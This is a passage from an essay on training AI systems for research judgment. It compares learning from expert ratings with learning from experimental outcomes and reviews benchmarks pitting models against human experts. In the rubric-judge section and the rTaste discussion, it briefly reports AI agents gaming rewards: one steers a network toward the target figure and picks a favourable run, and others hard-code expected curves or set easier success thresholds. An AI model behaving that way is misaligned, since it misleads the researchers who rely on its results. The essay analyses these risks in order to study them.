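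Forecasts are cheap, but the panels in Wen and colleagues' study were right about half the time, so a single noisy run of each method may be better value than asking five people for a forecast.

### Delay and credit

More GPUs can't remove the wait between rounds, because each batch of ideas depends on what the model learned from the last one. The 68 rounds in Si and colleagues' pre-training task include at least 28 hours of training. If each experiment took six months, as many do in biology, 68 rounds would take 34 years.

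Longer projects also make it harder to tell which decisions led to the result. A promising direction can fail because of a bad dataset, and a poor one can succeed because somebody noticed something unexpected. Suppose a project's result is the sum of 20 independent choices that matter equally, including the choice of direction. The direction then explains only 5% of the variation in results. If two directions differ by one standard deviation of a single choice's effect, comparing them would take about 300 projects in each, according to the sample-size formula. Using the same agent for all the later steps would reduce that number, but few laboratories could afford even 30 per direction.

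He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, argue that automated research therefore needs signs of progress that take few resources to measure and are available before the final result. They draw on fuzz testing, in which a program tries many inputs to find software bugs and uses feedback from each attempt to choose the next. In a simulated physics environment, an agent that tracked its intermediate progress discovered a hidden law. One simulation is limited evidence, and they propose controlled tests of whether such signs predict later success.

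Rewarding intermediate progress can also backfire. When Verma rewarded a search agent for several goals at once, it got better at supporting its answers with sources and keeping costs down, but its accuracy fell. Giving the extra rewards only for correct answers fixed this. But this doesn't help at the start of a hard project, when the model hasn't succeeded at anything yet and so gets no reward.

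### When small experiments pick the wrong winner

Researchers can save money by testing ideas on small models. Magnusson and colleagues measured how well this works by training 1,050 models, which covered 14 sizes and 25 collections of text and took about 820,000 GPU-hours. They then compared the collections in pairs. In about 80% of pairs, the collection that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also produced the better one at 1 billion.

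That is more useful than it may sound. If results at both sizes follow a normal distribution, pairwise accuracy is related to the correlation *ρ* between small and large results by

*accuracy* = 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/*π*

An accuracy of 80% implies a correlation of about 0.81, so choosing the option with the best small-scale result would achieve about 81% of the possible gain at the larger size. Repeating the small runs could reduce the errors caused by noise, but not those caused by real changes in the ranking between sizes. Magnusson and colleagues found that the trends for different collections often crossed, but had difficulty separating true crossings from noise.

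They also tried eight methods of extrapolating from several small sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. Scoring small models by the probability assigned to the correct answer instead of by accuracy helped more, making several benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the larger model's compute. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that small-model rankings matched larger-model rankings more closely on benchmarks where the differences between models were large compared with the noise. Across benchmarks, the ratio of these differences to the noise correlated at 0.79 with the accuracy of small-run decisions.

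Even a reliable ranking from small models can depend on an arbitrary setting. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a popular collection of web text with a version with more duplicates removed. The original gave better results at one common learning rate (the size of each training step), but the other version did at a slightly higher one. Training the small models at a tiny learning rate largely solved the problem. The small models' ranking of 23 collections then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from carefully tuned models about eight times larger.

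Small experiments can overstate or understate an idea's value:

- **Overstated:** Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared newer training algorithms with the standard one, AdamW. The best were 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.
- **Understated:** *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared transformers, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one.

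Rankings can also reverse between models much closer in size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), repeating the training data 36 times worked better than 24 times for a model with 35 million parameters, but clearly worse for one with 80 million. A generator rewarded for results at the smaller size would learn to favor 36 repetitions, the worse choice for a model little more than twice as large.

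Extrapolation works better in some settings. Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the early part of reinforcement learning runs, and for stable methods the curves predicted later performance well. This let them identify some methods that looked good early but would level off at lower performance than others. However, their longest forecast, which predicted performance at 100,000 GPU-hours, required a very large run of 50,000 GPU-hours to make.

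In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) point out that only larger experiments can establish whether small ones reliably predict results at larger scale. Developers can often afford to train their largest models only once, so they can't compare alternatives at that size. Researchers also can't use small models to study an ability that appears only above a certain size.

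### When outcomes overtake a copy of the experts

Because of these costs, it matters how many results a model needs before it beats a copy of the experts. In the earlier example with invented variances, even with unlimited expert scores, a copy of one expert had a correlation of at most 0.71 with true quality, and a copy of a large panel at most 0.82.

Suppose that an idea's quality is a weighted sum of *p* = 20 independent cues, and that a linear model has to learn the weights from *N* experiments on different ideas. Measure *σ*, the noise in a single result, in standard deviations of quality, and let it be 2. The gap between two random ideas is then typically a little over half the noise. The model's correlation with true quality is about

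*r* ≈ 1/√(1 + *pσ*²/(*N* − *p* − 1))

The last column of the table assumes that the experiments are small ones whose true results have a correlation of 0.81 with full-scale results.

| Ideas tested once each | Correlation with quality, full-scale experiments | Correlation with quality, small experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
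| 500 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.81 |

With 30 full-scale results, the outcome-trained model is far worse than either copy because it mostly learns noise. It overtakes the copy of one expert after about 100 results and the copy of the panel after about 180. With small experiments, it needs about 280 results to overtake the copy of one expert, and it never quite matches the copy of the panel. So a biased panel can remain the better teacher if researchers can afford only small experiments, which answer a slightly different question.

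The example also suggests that a developer training a judge should use runs to test new ideas rather than to make each label reliable. Testing about 180 ideas once each is enough to match the panel's copy. Four runs per idea would require about 60 ideas and 240 runs, and 63 runs per idea would require at least 1,260 runs, because estimating 20 weights takes at least 20 ideas. Repetition makes each label more reliable, but a new idea also provides information about how the cues matter. A laboratory deciding whether to adopt a particular method still needs repeated runs.

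The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. With 200 cues instead of 20, the model needs about 1,800 results to overtake the panel. A language model could consider far more cues, but it starts with knowledge about which ones are likely to matter, so it may need fewer results than a model that starts without that knowledge.

The calculation also assumes that the noise affects all ideas equally. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their coding agent couldn't carry out many promising ideas, which added errors to the rewards. If complicated ideas fail more often for this reason, more data will only strengthen the model's bias against them.

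### Results that no short experiment measures

Some research has no suitable outcome to measure at an affordable price. A new concept may not improve any score at first, and its value may lie in experiments that other people think of years later. Si and colleagues rewarded only effectiveness and suggest adding measures of novelty and interest. These measures would be useful but would bring human judgment back into the reward.

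The benefit of work to prevent rare disasters is hard to measure directly because the disasters seldom happen. Suppose that a safeguard halves an AI system's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Showing this directly with 80% power would take about 47,000 system-years of operation with the safeguard and as many without it. If only future systems could pose the danger, there are no system-years to observe, and the comparison could itself cause the harm.

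Researchers can instead measure something related, such as how often a current model deceives people in a staged test. A system trained on outcomes could become very good at improving that score, but its training data can't show how well the score predicts the future danger.

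## Combining expert judgment with experimental results

Experts can rate an idea before anyone tests it, so a laboratory can start from their estimate. It can then give experimental results more weight as they accumulate and become more reliable.

Suppose an expert estimates how much an idea would improve a score, and the error in that estimate has variance *τ*². The laboratory then tests the idea *n* times, and each run adds independent noise with variance *σ*². If both sources are unbiased and their errors are normally distributed, Bayes' rule weights each by the inverse of its variance. The average result gets the weight

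*w* = *nτ*² ÷ (*nτ*² + *σ*²)

and the expert's estimate gets the rest. With *τ* = 1 and *σ* = 2, one run gets a weight of 20%, four runs get 50% and 16 runs get 80%. The expert's opinion is therefore worth *σ*²/*τ*², or four runs. That saves a few dollars on a small language-model experiment, but two years in a field where each run takes six months and the laboratory can do only one at a time.

The rule works badly if the expert is biased. If the expert overrates fashionable ideas by 1 point, the combined estimate for one is still too high by 0.5 points after four runs and by 0.1 points after 36.

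It also works badly if the laboratory trusts the expert too much. Suppose the laboratory believes *τ* is 0.5 when its true value is 1, so it treats the opinion as worth 16 runs instead of four. After 16 runs, the combined estimate has an expected squared error of 0.31. The correct weights would give 0.20, and ignoring the expert would give 0.25.

This mistake is easy to make with a panel. If ten experts each have an error variance of 1 and their errors are independent, their average has a variance of 0.1 and is as informative as 40 runs. If half of each expert's variance comes from an error they all share, the average has a variance of 0.55 and is only as informative as about seven runs. The laboratory has to compare the experts' past estimates with results to find out how large the shared error is.

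### Imitating first, then learning from results

The simplest way to combine the two is to train a model to imitate experts, then continue training it on outcomes. AlphaProof was trained roughly this way on mathematical proofs. The best evidence about when to switch from imitation to outcomes comes from chip manufacturing, although it involved searching for good settings rather than training a language model.

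Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, had engineers and algorithms compete to develop a simulated process for etching a hole in a silicon dioxide film. Each combination of settings cost a notional $1,000 to test, plus $1,000 per batch. The best of six process engineers met the target for $105,000. Three algorithms started with no knowledge of the process and chose each experiment using a statistical model of earlier results. Only 13 of their 300 attempts beat the best engineer.

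The researchers then gave the algorithms the engineer's early results and a narrower range of settings to search. With the best algorithm and the best-timed handover, the median cost fell to $52,000. After the earliest handover, the algorithms usually cost more than the engineer working alone. Late handovers also raised the cost, because the engineer's attempts at fine-tuning were expensive and didn't help the algorithms much.

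This fits the weighting rule, because the engineer knew enough to find the right region but not enough to meet the final tolerances cheaply. However, Kanarik and colleagues found the best moment to hand over to the algorithm by trying five, and they say that identifying it in advance is still an open problem. A language model that has read the literature might also need less help than these algorithms did.

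Imitation can be a bad first stage of training if the examples are poor. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, fine-tuned a small model on research plans that another model had summarized from published papers. Those plans met 24.1% of the grading criteria. The small model's own plans met 12.0% before fine-tuning and 3.4% after it. The model had learned the style of the examples, even their opening word, but began to ignore explicit requirements. This is stronger evidence against imitating vague examples than against imitating experts, but a developer should still check that imitation has helped before training on outcomes.

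### Letting a judge choose what to run

In another design, a judge chooses which ideas to test, and the experimental results determine which of them are labeled good. A bad choice by the judge wastes a run and may leave a better idea untested, but it doesn't put a false label in the training data.

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could predict which of two machine-learning programs would score higher on a hidden test, without running them. The better language model was right on 61.5% of 18,438 pairs. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores gave the right answer 72.2% of the time.

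Under the normal model used earlier for small and large experiments, these accuracies imply correlations with the true result of about 0.35 for the judge and 0.64 for the run. If the two make independent errors, combining them would raise accuracy only from 72% to about 74%. The judge's opinion provides about a fifth as much information as a run, so it is much more useful for choosing what to run than for questioning a result.

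Zheng and colleagues built an agent that writes ten candidate programs, compares them with the judge and runs one. On five scientific tasks, the agent reached its best performance in a sixth of the time an ordinary agent took. The judge was less impressive with more options, picking the best of five programs 31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Research preference models and pilot experiments

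Foster and colleagues used the same design and also tried small pilot experiments. Their agent chose one of 15 candidate programs to run at each step. They call their judges AI research preference models. The "inference-only" version reads the candidates' plans and code, as well as earlier programs and their scores. The "agentic" version runs pilots before choosing.

Neither version trains on expert labels or updates its weights when results arrive. Both get their expertise from the underlying language model's original training and their knowledge of the current task from the prompt. The researchers used past outcomes to improve the inference-only version's instructions, but this raised its accuracy only from 57.7% to 59.0%. The agentic version's published prompts include the pilot results but have no place for earlier programs' scores, although the paper describes this version as an extension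 of the inference-only one.

The candidates are modified versions of the program with the best validation score so far, and the judge compares them in a knockout tournament. The tasks come from AIRS-Bench, a benchmark based on published papers in areas such as language, mathematics and bioinformatics. The agent had 24 hours on one H200 chip for each attempt and made ten attempts per task. The score for a result *s* is

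(*φ*(*s*) − *φ*(worst)) ÷ (*φ*(best published) − *φ*(worst)), where *φ*(*s*) = −log₁₀|*s* − perfect|

The logarithm means that halving the remaining error earns the same credit however small that error already is.

| How the agent chose among candidates | Average score after 24 hours | Hours needed to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| Inference-only judge | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| Agentic judge | 0.729 | 15.5 |

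The pilots ran on the same chip and within the same 24 hours, so the score of 0.729 already accounts for the time they took. They slowed the agent at first, but it caught up later. Pilots were nominally limited to five minutes per decision, but a slow experiment could run longer. The researchers told the model it had 45 minutes because it otherwise stopped too early. To save time, they went back to random choices whenever the agent was debugging. The main results don't count the time the language model spent thinking. Counting it would lower the inference-only score to 0.708.

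The evidence that these judges help is fairly weak. A random run with either judge beat a random run without one about 59% of the time, but the 95% intervals extend down to 50.7% for the inference-only version and 50.2% for the agentic one. Those figures are no evidence that pilots are better than reading alone, despite the higher average score.

A separate test on about 1,000 pairs of programs gives stronger support for pilots. GPT-5 picked the better program in 65% of pairs without pilots and in 79% with five minutes of them. Thirty minutes raised this to 83% and four hours to 84%, so most of the benefit came from the first five minutes. Pilots were more accurate when they used all the training data instead of a sample, and less accurate when the model simplified them by leaving out features that the full program relied on, such as its learning-rate schedule.

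### Staying close to the expert-trained model

The KL penalty described earlier can also keep a model close to an expert-trained starting point. Training then maximizes the average reward minus *β* times the KL divergence from the starting model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that this amounts to a Bayesian update. The ideal trained model proposes idea *x* with probability

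*π**(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) · *e*^(*r*(*x*)/*β*) ÷ *Z*

Here *π*₀(*x*) is the starting model's probability, *r*(*x*) is the reward, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that, for any model *π*, the penalized reward equals *β* log *Z* − *β* · KL(*π*‖*π**), so it is highest when *π* matches *π**.

Suppose the expert-trained model is 100 times as likely to propose a conventional idea as an unusual one, but the unusual one earns 0.5 more reward. With *β* = 0.5, the conventional idea remains 37 times as likely. With *β* = 0.1, the unusual idea becomes about 1.5 times as likely as the conventional one.

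Developers usually keep *β* fixed, so an average reward from a hundred experiments moves the model no further than the same reward from one. The weighting rule would give the hundred experiments more influence, and a developer could get the same effect by dividing *β* by the number of independent results averaged in the reward.

If the starting model has zero probability of generating an idea, training leaves that probability at zero, however good the idea is. A very small probability causes nearly the same problem. If the starting model would generate an idea once in a million attempts, a training run of 100,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of finding it, unless training on related ideas makes the idea more likely.

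Without the penalty, a fully optimized model would propose only the highest-reward idea, which is an extreme form of diversity collapse. In practice, training stops long before that, and the penalty may hold back useful learning. When Goel and colleagues removed it, their small model's plans went from meeting 23.3% of the criteria to meeting 29.7%, according to a stronger AI grader. But they started with a general-purpose model, so this doesn't show what happens when the penalty protects good expert judgment.

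### Rubrics for what the metric misses

An experiment's score may not show whether the experiment was a fair test. A developer can have experts write a rubric, or list of grading criteria, for qualities the score doesn't measure.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train an agent called Faraday to reproduce figures from published papers. Rewarding the agent only for matching the figure would work poorly, because it could hard-code the expected curve. Faraday had only an hour on a seventh of an H200 chip, so it often had to decide how to shrink an experiment while preserving its purpose.

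Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task. The rubric covered the match with the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to its method, use of the compute budget and scientific integrity. A judge based on GPT-5.5 then inspected the code and could rerun it. In the final stages of training, the reward was the average of three judgments. Faraday therefore learned from opinions about experiments it had already run, which avoids the prejudgement that Silver and Sutton criticize. But no human expert wrote the rubrics, and human rankings were used only as a check.

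For that check, 19 researchers ranked six attempts at each of several tasks. Falck and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relationship and −1 for opposite ones.

| Comparison | Kendall's *τ* | Approximate share of pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge and researchers | 0.19 | 60% |
| Simpler judge without task-specific rubrics, and researchers | 0.15 | 58% |
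| Two researchers | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and itself | 0.66 | 83% |

When the two judges clearly disagreed about a pair, researchers sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which wasn't significantly more than half. The paper concludes that the rubric judge reliably captures human taste, but these figures support only the weaker claim that the judge is consistent and agrees with researchers somewhat less than they agree with one another. The test used tasks on which the judges disagreed, so agreement could be higher on other tasks.

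The judge agreed with researchers more often when its verdicts were strongest. In 41 comparisons where it put Faraday well ahead of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, researchers ranked Faraday first in 29, compared with about 14 expected by chance. By the judge's own scores, Faraday also beat both agents on 60% of tasks from scientific fields outside its training. Faraday is a 27-billion-parameter model that directs a GPT-5.5 coding agent, so its lead suggests that training improved how it planned and supervised the work. But the same judge supplied the training reward, so some of the lead may come from over-optimizing for the judge's scores.

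A rubric can distinguish between attempts that a reward for matching the figure alone might treat as equally good. In one replication, the original figure showed neural networks that had learned to produce a regular rhythm. Faraday's first training attempt failed and its coding agent began to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. The competing GPT-5.5 agent steered its network towards the rhythm and selected a favourable version.

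Faraday's reward averages scores on five criteria, so an attempt that scores zero for integrity and full marks on the other four would still earn 0.8. A developer could instead give no reward to any attempt that fails the integrity check.

Rubrics are riskier when nobody runs the experiment. Goel and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, using a copy of the original model to grade them against rubrics extracted from papers. Experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons with the original model's plans and expected better outcomes from them, but found them more feasible in only 36%. As training went on, the grader gave the plans better scores for cost and effort, while a stronger model gave them worse ones.

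### Testing ideas that experts would reject

The case for starting with experts is strongest when most options are useless. In the chip-making game, a random combination of settings had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target. The engineer's narrower range raised the chance to 0.27%, about 90 times as high. A laboratory that can run only a hundred experiments needs that kind of help.

The opposing argument is that results also reflect expert judgment, because experts choose which experiments to run. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* points out that chemists tend to choose familiar conditions and reagents they can easily buy. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* adds that reaction datasets leave out failures, and models trained on such data make confident but wrong predictions about unfamiliar molecules. Training on outcomes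 therefore doesn't remove expert bias if experts chose all the experiments. When nobody tests an idea, *n* stays at zero in the weighting rule, and the expert's estimate never changes.

A laboratory can limit this problem by giving expert advice less weight as experiments accumulate. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) describes a system that increases the assumed variance of the expert's errors with the square of the number of experiments. Even if the expert gives deliberately bad advice, the system eventually does at least as well as it would have without the expert. That guarantee applies only in the long run, so a laboratory with a small budget could still spend it all following bad advice.

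Good advice also loses its influence under such a schedule. In the earlier example, adding 0.1*n*² to *τ*² raises the weight on ten results from 71% to 96%. If the expert was unbiased and the original *τ* was correct, the change increases the expected squared error from 0.29 to 0.37.

A more direct approach is to reserve some experiments for ideas that the experts didn't choose. In *BO-Muse* (2023), each batch contains one experiment chosen by a person and one chosen by an algorithm, and the person and the algorithm both learn from the two results. A laboratory could reserve a smaller share of its experiments and pick them at random from the low-rated ideas. Random selection matters because a judge with the experts' biases would probably choose the low-rated ideas that look most conventional.

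Suppose a laboratory's favoured ideas succeed 20% of the time, and experts expect an unfamiliar type of idea to succeed 5% of the time. The laboratory reserves 20 experiments for the unfamiliar type and will change its mind if at least four succeed. If the true success rate is 30%, it will discover the experts' mistake 89% of the time. If the experts are right, it will wrongly change its mind less than 2% of the time, but it will average three fewer successes than if it had used those experiments to test its favoured ideas.

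Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how many experiments follow. If the experts are wrong, the 20 reserved runs produce two extra successes on average, and switching to the better type can add an average of 0.1 successes per later experiment. With 100 later experiments, and ignoring false alarms, the test is worthwhile if there is more than about a 22% chance that the experts are this wrong. With 1,000 later experiments, the threshold falls to about 3%. A large automated laboratory should therefore explore more than a student with one year of funding.

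Reserved runs won't expose the experts' mistake if the coding agent can't implement the unusual ideas properly or if their benefits take years to appear.

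## Direct comparisons of AI systems and human researchers

How much a laboratory should rely on experts depends partly on whether AI systems already choose experiments better than experts do. TASTE can't be used to test this because it scores agreement with experts, and neither can the forecasting contest on 45 published pairs, because people were asked for quick guesses. Two tests from October 2026 come closer, with models committing to their choices before experiments check them.

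### Reaching an expert's score with less computing

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, a person or a model has 40 chip-hours to improve a numerical score. The participant only describes experiments in words, and a separate coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 runs them. The agent isn't told whether a request came from a human. Another model checks that no description leaves research decisions to the coding agent.

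The eight tasks are secret so that future models can't train on them. They include selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn published one unused task as an example, in which participants choose 500 million tokens of training text from raw web pages in nine languages. Every language counts equally towards the score, but the pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and 12 million of Zulu. An equal share for each language would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times, and the participant has to decide whether that is a good use of the token budget.

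Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks, from organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and didn't allow AI help with designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Each model made six attempts, all of which counted. Using only the best expert attempt favors the humans. If three experts' scores were drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the best would be on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

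The main measure is the compute multiplier:

*compute multiplier* = expert's GPU hours to reach a score ÷ model's GPU hours to reach the same score

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a given score divided by the time the model took, where that score is the lower of their two final scores. Suppose a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert finishes at 1 after 40 hours. If a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2, and the extra 0.5 doesn't count. If a weaker model finishes at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had reached 0.6 after 10, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean over attempts and tasks, so multipliers of 2 and 0.5 average to 1. They compare models far from the expert level with a reference model and then convert the result.

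The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because there are few tasks and the multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude from task to task. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, but its interval of 0.76 to 3.81 includes parity with the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

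### Faster progress in efficiency than in final scores

According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The models' final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of how quickly the models reached them, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration.

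Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference. Suppose that near the end of an attempt, each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score, so the expert reaches 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.5. If its successor scores 0.2 higher at every point, it reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1. The multiplier has quadrupled to 2, but the final score has risen by only 22%. The multiplier would matter more to a laboratory that needs results sooner, and the final score would matter more to one that needs the best possible solution.

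The better solutions mostly came from combining known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 official submissions by novelty, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, of which 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one.

Experts still seemed to handle noise better. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured the variation between runs in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

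This weakness may have had little effect on the models' results, because Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick, checkable feedback. Scoring has little noise and usually takes less than ten minutes. They acknowledge that this choice may overstate how well models would do in frontier research, where people often have to invent their own measure of progress.

The researchers hid the metric and validation data on four tasks to test how much the models depended on a clear score. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts had worked with the metric visible, so the lower figures understate how the models would compare with experts who also had to guess it. Without the metric and validation data, the models nearly always built their own test sets. Opus 4.5 mostly took its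 test sets from its training data, and they often predicted the real score poorly.

### Choosing among one's own ideas

TasteVal supplies both the problem and the score. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) instead gave six models seven recent language-processing papers and let them decide what to test. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments working alone and five more as a team of copies of itself. One provider refused one request, which left 415 experiments.

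Before any experiment ran, the agent stated a hypothesis for each one and a threshold for success, such as a difference of at least 5 percentage points. It then estimated each experiment's chance of success and ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile it thought they were. A separate coding agent attempted all 415 experiments, with up to 45 minutes each on one chip, and 412 produced a result. Laboratories usually never learn what their rejected proposals would have shown, and running even the lowest-ranked experiments avoids this problem.

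Three other language model instances then audited the results. Kanke counts 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that language-model reviewers considered non-obvious. The agents often proposed the same idea. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models first proposed the same check of a correctness argument.

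The experiment that an agent ranked highest of its five was also the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent wrote down first did about as well. The highest-ranked experiment was the favourite 3 percentage points more often (95% interval −8 to 15), so the ranking could have been moderately useful or no use at all. Agents tended to write down obvious experiments first, and 47% of the time they also ranked the first one highest.

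The agents' forecasts were more accurate than a simple base rate. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), where lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the success rate on the other papers. However, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five registered plans predicted the results about equally well, so searching the literature and reading the paper's code hadn't measurably improved the agents' predictions.

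Success rates are hard to compare because agents set their own thresholds. Four agents tested the same claim about one paper, and the reviewers thought all four results supported it. Three had set the threshold at 5 points and met it, while the fourth had set it at 8 and missed it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter tests and met their thresholds in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Using this success rate as a reward would probably teach a model to set easier thresholds.

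Another weakness is that the auditors' ratings are opinions, even though the auditors had seen the results. Two of the three auditor models were also among those being compared. Kanke found that auditors and agents both tended to favor obvious follow-ups, so a preference shared by language models could make the agents' first choices look better than they were.

There was also no human baseline. Researchers might have chosen better than the agents, but the two NeurIPS committees agreed on which papers to highlight at close to the rate expected by chance, which is a reason not to assume so. The agents knew that every experiment would be run, and they might have ranked more carefully if the ranking had decided which ones were run.

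### METR's evidence on research tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers research tasks with and without checkable answers in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It rates each task by how long people take to finish it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete. Time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original data, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

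The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more certain than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the task times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

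Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America reports that they fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations they designed useful. Yet the same article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings may be consistent if the bar was lower than usefulness. Both are based on expert ratings of proposals, so they have the same limits as TASTE.

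AI performance on benchmarks also differs from performance in daily research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects are messier than benchmark tasks in many ways, so poor research judgment is only one possible reason for the gap.

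### Good iteration with mediocre first guesses

The difference between TasteVal and rTaste probably comes largely from feedback. In TasteVal, a bad experiment uses a small part of the budget, and the score soon reveals the mistake. In rTaste, the agents had to rank their ideas without seeing any results.

Suppose one of five ideas is clearly the best. An agent that picks one at random finds it 20% of the time, but one that can test three at random and compare the results finds it 60% of the time. A system can therefore be excellent at improving a given metric even if its first guesses are mediocre. Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments fit this explanation, since starting from researchers' ideas made little difference once agents could test and replace them.

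Feedback of this kind doesn't help with choosing the question, because a score on one problem can't reveal that another problem was more important. The evidence here is much weaker. Hall and Myers's comparison with a political scientist and METR's results on evaluation design both suggest that choosing questions is a weak point for models. But none of these tests had humans and models choose questions, pursued all of them and compared what they learned. I would put

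 more trust in the finding that the best systems can beat experts at iterating towards a given metric than in any claim about who chooses better questions.

This gap in the evidence affects forecasts of AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the parts they did.

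### What these tests can't say about training

Even a decisive win for Opus 5.5 wouldn't show that outcome-based training works better than expert imitation. These tests compare finished models, and developers disclose little about how those models were trained. Opus 5.5's lead might come from training on experimental results, wider knowledge or more careful reasoning. More reasoning raised Opus 5.0's compute multiplier without any change to its weights. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the leading laboratories may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, in which case the improvement is a by-product of something else.

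Outside researchers can't easily fill in the missing details. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Details of how to train research taste would presumably raise the same concern.

A controlled comparison has to change one thing at a time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) studied a related problem by randomly assigning people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up the same fine-tuning program. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, it is reasonable to credit the difference to the model, but not to any particular part of its training.

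To compare the two training methods, researchers would need to start with identical copies of one model and vary only the labels, training one copy on expert ratings and the other on experimental results. They could collect 2,000 proposals, have experts rate them all, and then run every proposed experiment.

| Version of the model | Labels for the same 2,000 proposals |
|---|---|
| Expert-trained | Ratings by researchers who haven't seen the results |
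| Outcome-trained | Measured results |
| Combined | The ratings first, then the results |
| Control | The results, shuffled so that they no longer match the proposals |

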